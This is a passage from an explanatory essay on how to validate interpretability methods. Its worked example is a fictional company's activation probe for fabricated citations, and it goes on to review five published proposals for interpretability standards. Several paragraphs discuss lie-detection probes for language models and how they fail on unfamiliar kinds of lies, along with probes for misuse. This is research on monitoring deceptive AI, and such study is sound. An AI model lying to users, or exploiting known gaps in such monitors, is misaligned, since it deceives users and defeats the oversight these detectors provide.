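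A database lookup alone isn't reliable enough to label a reference as fabricated. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that the databases had failed to confirm, 8 of them (10.7%) turned out to be real. Scored against labels like these, a perfect detector would appear to miss more than a tenth of the fabricated references. Chen and colleagues added a web search to their database check, and two experts who reviewed 200 of the labels agreed with 93% of them. The team has a librarian check every reference that the database can't find. Like Chen and colleagues, it also keeps all references on the same topic together in either the training or the test data, so the probe can't score well by memorising the names that go with a topic.

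### New subjects and a fixed threshold

The assistant's users will ask for things that the training data doesn't cover, and this can matter a lot. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors that, with the most data and the deepest access to the model, had an average AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. Training on more examples of the same kind made the results on other kinds slightly worse on average. The team should therefore focus on making its training examples more varied, not just on adding more.

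The team trained the probe on references in science and medicine, and now tests it on history, law and requests in Spanish. The probe does nearly as well on history and Spanish, but it catches only 58% of the fabricated references in law. The team decides to look up all 5,000 law references a day and use the probe on the other 95,000, for which 25,000 lookups remain. Narrowing a claim after seeing the results is reasonable, but the team then has to test the narrower claim on new data. Otherwise, it could keep removing failures until only successes remained.

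It sets the threshold on 5,000 references that it used for neither training nor testing, so that the probe flags 26% of them. It then runs the probe once on 10,000 new references, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 fabricated references | 1,640 (82%) | 360 |
| 8,000 real references | 960 (12%) | 7,040 |

The probe flags 26% of the new references too, so the threshold has held. In use, that will mean about 24,700 lookups a day. With the same number of lookups, the text classifier catches 73% of the fabricated references, so the probe narrowly meets both parts of the claim. If the errors are independent, the 95% margin around the probe's 82% catch rate is 1.7 percentage points. With 500 fabricated references instead of 2,000, the margin would have been 3.4 points, and the team could not have ruled out a true rate below 80%.

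A probe with the same error rates would be useless to a conference organiser, because fabricated citations are so rare in accepted papers that false alarms would far outnumber real detections, as they do with lies. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites a scan of 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025, which found only 100 fabricated citations. The team therefore has to state in its claim where it will use the probe.

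### Side effects and human readers

The probe only reads activations, so it can't change what the assistant writes. A team that steers or edits a model has more to test. Chen and colleagues also identified a small set of neurons linked to errors in citations. Suppressing these neurons made the model's references more accurate, while suppressing random neurons did not. This control shows that the choice of neurons mattered, but a company would also need to know what else had changed. Barez and colleagues propose a score for this:

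specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects| on all behaviours tested, including the target

Suppose suppressing the neurons cuts fabrication by 12 percentage points, lowers accuracy on medical questions by 3 and raises refusals by 1. The specificity is 12/16, or 0.75. If all three effects were three times as large, the specificity would still be 0.75, although accuracy on medical questions would fall by 9 points. Specificity also leaves out untested behaviour. It is safer to set a separate limit for each side effect before making the change.

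A method whose output people read has to be tested with those people. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much more often people correctly predict a model's behaviour, or repair its errors, with an explanation than without one. Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise want researchers to measure task performance, not whether users find an explanation plausible or satisfying.

Suppose the company also wants to show the probe's scores to librarians who check references by hand. This is a new role, so the earlier results don't cover it. The team gives 60 librarians 40 references each, half of them fabricated, and too little time to look them all up. One group sees the probe's scores, another sees the same scores shuffled among the references, and a third sees no scores. Nobody tells the librarians whether their scores are real. On average, librarians with real scores find 16 of the 20 fabricated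 references, those with no scores find 14, and those with shuffled scores find 12. The real scores help, but the librarians also trust scores that are wrong, so if the probe stopped working, they would do worse than if they had never had it.

### When to stop

If the company looks up only the references that the probe flags, it will never find the fabricated ones that the probe misses. The team therefore sets aside 1,000 lookups a week for references chosen at random, about 200 of which will be fabricated. Before the launch, it agrees to switch to the text classifier if the probe flags fewer than 75% of the fabricated references in a weekly sample. A probe that still catches 82% would fail this test by chance less than once in a hundred weeks.

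A new model requires new tests even if the weekly results are good. Its activations differ from the old model's, so the team has to retrain the probe. The problem itself may also have changed. In Naser's audit, Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated more references than Claude 3.5 Haiku (56.8% against 48.8%), while GPT-5-mini fabricated far fewer than GPT-4o-mini (11.4% against 45.3%).

Six months later, the company adopts a model that fabricates only 10% of its references. The same number of lookups now covers a larger share of the fabricated ones, and the retrained probe catches 88% of them. But the text classifier catches 85%, so the probe's lead is smaller than the 5 percentage points the team had required. The team retires the probe because, although it still works, its small advantage doesn't justify retraining it for every new model.

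### How much evidence each role needs

A team that only wants ideas for experiments doesn't need all ten steps. The table lists the minimum requirements for each role and shows which are a synthesis and which come from a published proposal.

| Role | Minimum evidence | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | A way to check the hypothesis without the method | Synthesis |
| Debugging | A null test, success on planted bugs of the relevant kind, few alarms on sound models, and users who repair more bugs with the tool than without it | Comparison of users: Barez and colleagues. Rest: synthesis |
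| Detecting | Error rates at a fixed threshold on independently labelled cases, including expected shifts, and a fair comparison with the simplest rival | Synthesis |
| Editing or steering | Success on tests that resemble real use, a random change of the same size as a control, and a limit on each side effect | Random control and side-effect tests: Barez and colleagues. Rest: synthesis |
| Supporting a release decision | The evidence above for whatever the method does in the decision, success in blind audits of models with hidden flaws, a statement of how much of the model the method covered, and a result that would delay the release | Statement of coverage: Barez and colleagues. Rest: synthesis |

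The first row requires little evidence, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements. That exemption ends when somebody uses the result for another purpose. For example, before the company blocks references based on a latent that seems to respond to invented ones, it needs the evidence listed in the row for detectors.

### Five published proposals

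*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong, reproducible if it holds up when researchers repeat the analysis or change the inputs, and predictive if researchers can use it to predict what the model will do in new conditions.

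A translation example shows why an interpretation has to be tested by its predictions. A model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish must give the doctor a grammatical gender. Suppose one neuron makes the translation masculine, and that in the training data all the doctors were men and all the men were doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Both interpretations fit the training data perfectly, but they make different predictions about a sentence in which the doctor is a woman. Researchers therefore have to test the model on such a sentence before deciding whether to change the model.

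Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their standard, and none meets all of it:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts named by experts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, then base their answer on those concepts. "Attention" here means explaining an output by how strongly the model linked each pair of words.

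Ratings for whole families of methods hide a lot of variation. Probing is rated "yes" for reproducibility, which in this proposal includes working on unfamiliar data, yet several lie-detection probes failed on new kinds of lies. The misuse probes for Gemini did much better. The standard also doesn't require a comparison with a simpler method, so a steering direction could meet all three conditions and still work worse than a sentence in the prompt.

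Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist for research papers with five questions:

- Does the paper define precisely what the explanation is for?
- Could an experiment refute its claims?
- Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits its aim, instead of relying on a picture?
- Does it describe a concrete use, and not just a vague benefit such as trust?
- Does it test the method with people in the intended setting, or with a measure that researchers have shown to predict how people perform there?

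They acknowledge that perhaps no single paper meets all five items on the checklist, but say earlier research has met each one separately. They also want conference reviewers to give credit for designing good tests. The checklist suits explanations that people read, and applying it would have exposed many of the problems with attribution maps. It is less suitable for an automatic detector because it doesn't cover thresholds, error rates or rivals.

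Lan and colleagues are more concerned with what happens after publication. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that differences in their methods made them impossible to compare. Replications, failed experiments and criticisms that could settle such disputes often stay in forum threads and private messages. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers can post them at any time, trace which results a claim depends on, and gradually turn good practice into guidelines. They cite two precedents from other fields: MIAME, which specifies what biologists must report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes, and GRADE, which rates the certainty of medical evidence.

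One hypothetical audit examines a study of a model that reads descriptions of patients and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. The study uses activation patching to find the components responsible for that label. The auditors approve its data, corrupted prompts and baselines, and they reproduce its main results. Then they notice that it measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When they instead measure the difference between the model's raw scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several of the components have little effect or the opposite effect.

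For example, suppose the raw scores for "urgent", "non-urgent" and an irrelevant word are 2, 2 and 3. The probability of "urgent" is e² / (e² + e² + e³), or 21%. If patching a component raises the first two scores to 3, that probability rises to 33%, although "urgent" still scores no higher than "non-urgent".

Of the five proposals, only continuous review is designed to keep checking a result as methods and models change. But it depends on many researchers doing work that brings them little credit. Lan and colleagues suggest public profiles and portfolios as incentives, but acknowledge that they have not yet attracted users or tested the idea.

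*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. The researcher chooses a set of questions about the model, such as what it would output if one component were switched off, and the kinds of explanation to consider. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over the questions q of D(model's actual answer to q, answer that e predicts)

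where D measures how far apart the two answers are. If even the best explanation has a large error, the researcher has considered the wrong kind. If several incompatible explanations have equally small errors, the researcher should report them all instead of picking one. The report should also include null tests and show how much the result varies with the data, the random seed and the choices made in the analysis.

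The paper argues that practical benchmarks need these safeguards too, since a method can also seem useful by luck. This is a good reply to the view that usefulness makes statistics unnecessary. But L(e) doesn't measure whether anyone needs the answers, and researchers could choose questions that favour their preferred explanation. They would have to disclose their choice of questions, so readers could at least object to it.

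Barez and colleagues' recommendations are the closest to the ten steps, because they include baselines, repeated runs and tests of side effects. But Barez and colleagues also say that a strong method should do well on all five of their dimensions, which include causal validity and human interpretability. The citation probe could fail on both and still be good at choosing which references to look up.

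### Objections

Lan and colleagues disagree with researchers who think it is too early for standards because the field is young and its techniques change quickly. They argue that general approaches such as activation patching and steering are likely to last, and that early drafts of a standard reveal where researchers disagree. They also say nobody should rely on an audit system until people have tried it out and improved it.

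The objection is strongest against standards that prescribe a particular score. If the field had made reconstruction accuracy the standard measure of sparse autoencoders in 2024, researchers would have spent even longer improving a score that was a poor measure of usefulness. The objection is much weaker against the ten steps, because they let the team choose the score. Null tests and comparisons with simpler methods will make sense for future techniques too.

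The compute and labelling needed for validation are a bigger obstacle for some roles than for others. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several null tests need at most one extra run of the model, and 20 repetitions are enough for the usual level of significance. The amount of labelling can also be manageable. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors reached an average AUC of 0.92 with 100 labelled transcripts and access to one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000, though only for the kind of lie they were trained on.

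The librarian would be the fictional company's biggest expense. The 10,000 lookups for the final test would take under three and a half hours at 1.2 seconds per reference, the median speed in Naser's audit. If about 11% of the references missing from the database were real, the librarian would have to check about 2,240 to confirm 2,000 fabricated ones. At two minutes each, that would take about 75 hours, which a company that sells a writing assistant can afford.

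Trials with people and blind audits cost far more, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that testing all five of their dimensions may be too expensive for large studies. A small team that can't afford these tests can give the method a less demanding role. For example, it can use a debugging tool it hasn't tested on users to suggest hypotheses, then check each one directly. A company that wants to cite the method as evidence that a model is safe to release has less excuse for skipping the tests, because much of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people.

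Checklists can also give false assurance. Lan and colleagues warn of this and want their guidelines to be only one part of judging a study. In their heart-attack example, the study passed every check until the auditors looked at how it measured success. The citation team could have ticked "null test" after shuffling the labels and never learned that a probe on a random model reached 0.78. It could also have ticked "baseline" after beating a classifier it had hardly tuned.

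Publishing how many versions of each method were tried makes an unfair comparison harder to hide, such as one between 200 versions of a probe and one version of a classifier. It also helps if someone with no stake in the probe chooses the competing method and the test data, because the team that built the probe may not think of the cases where it fails.
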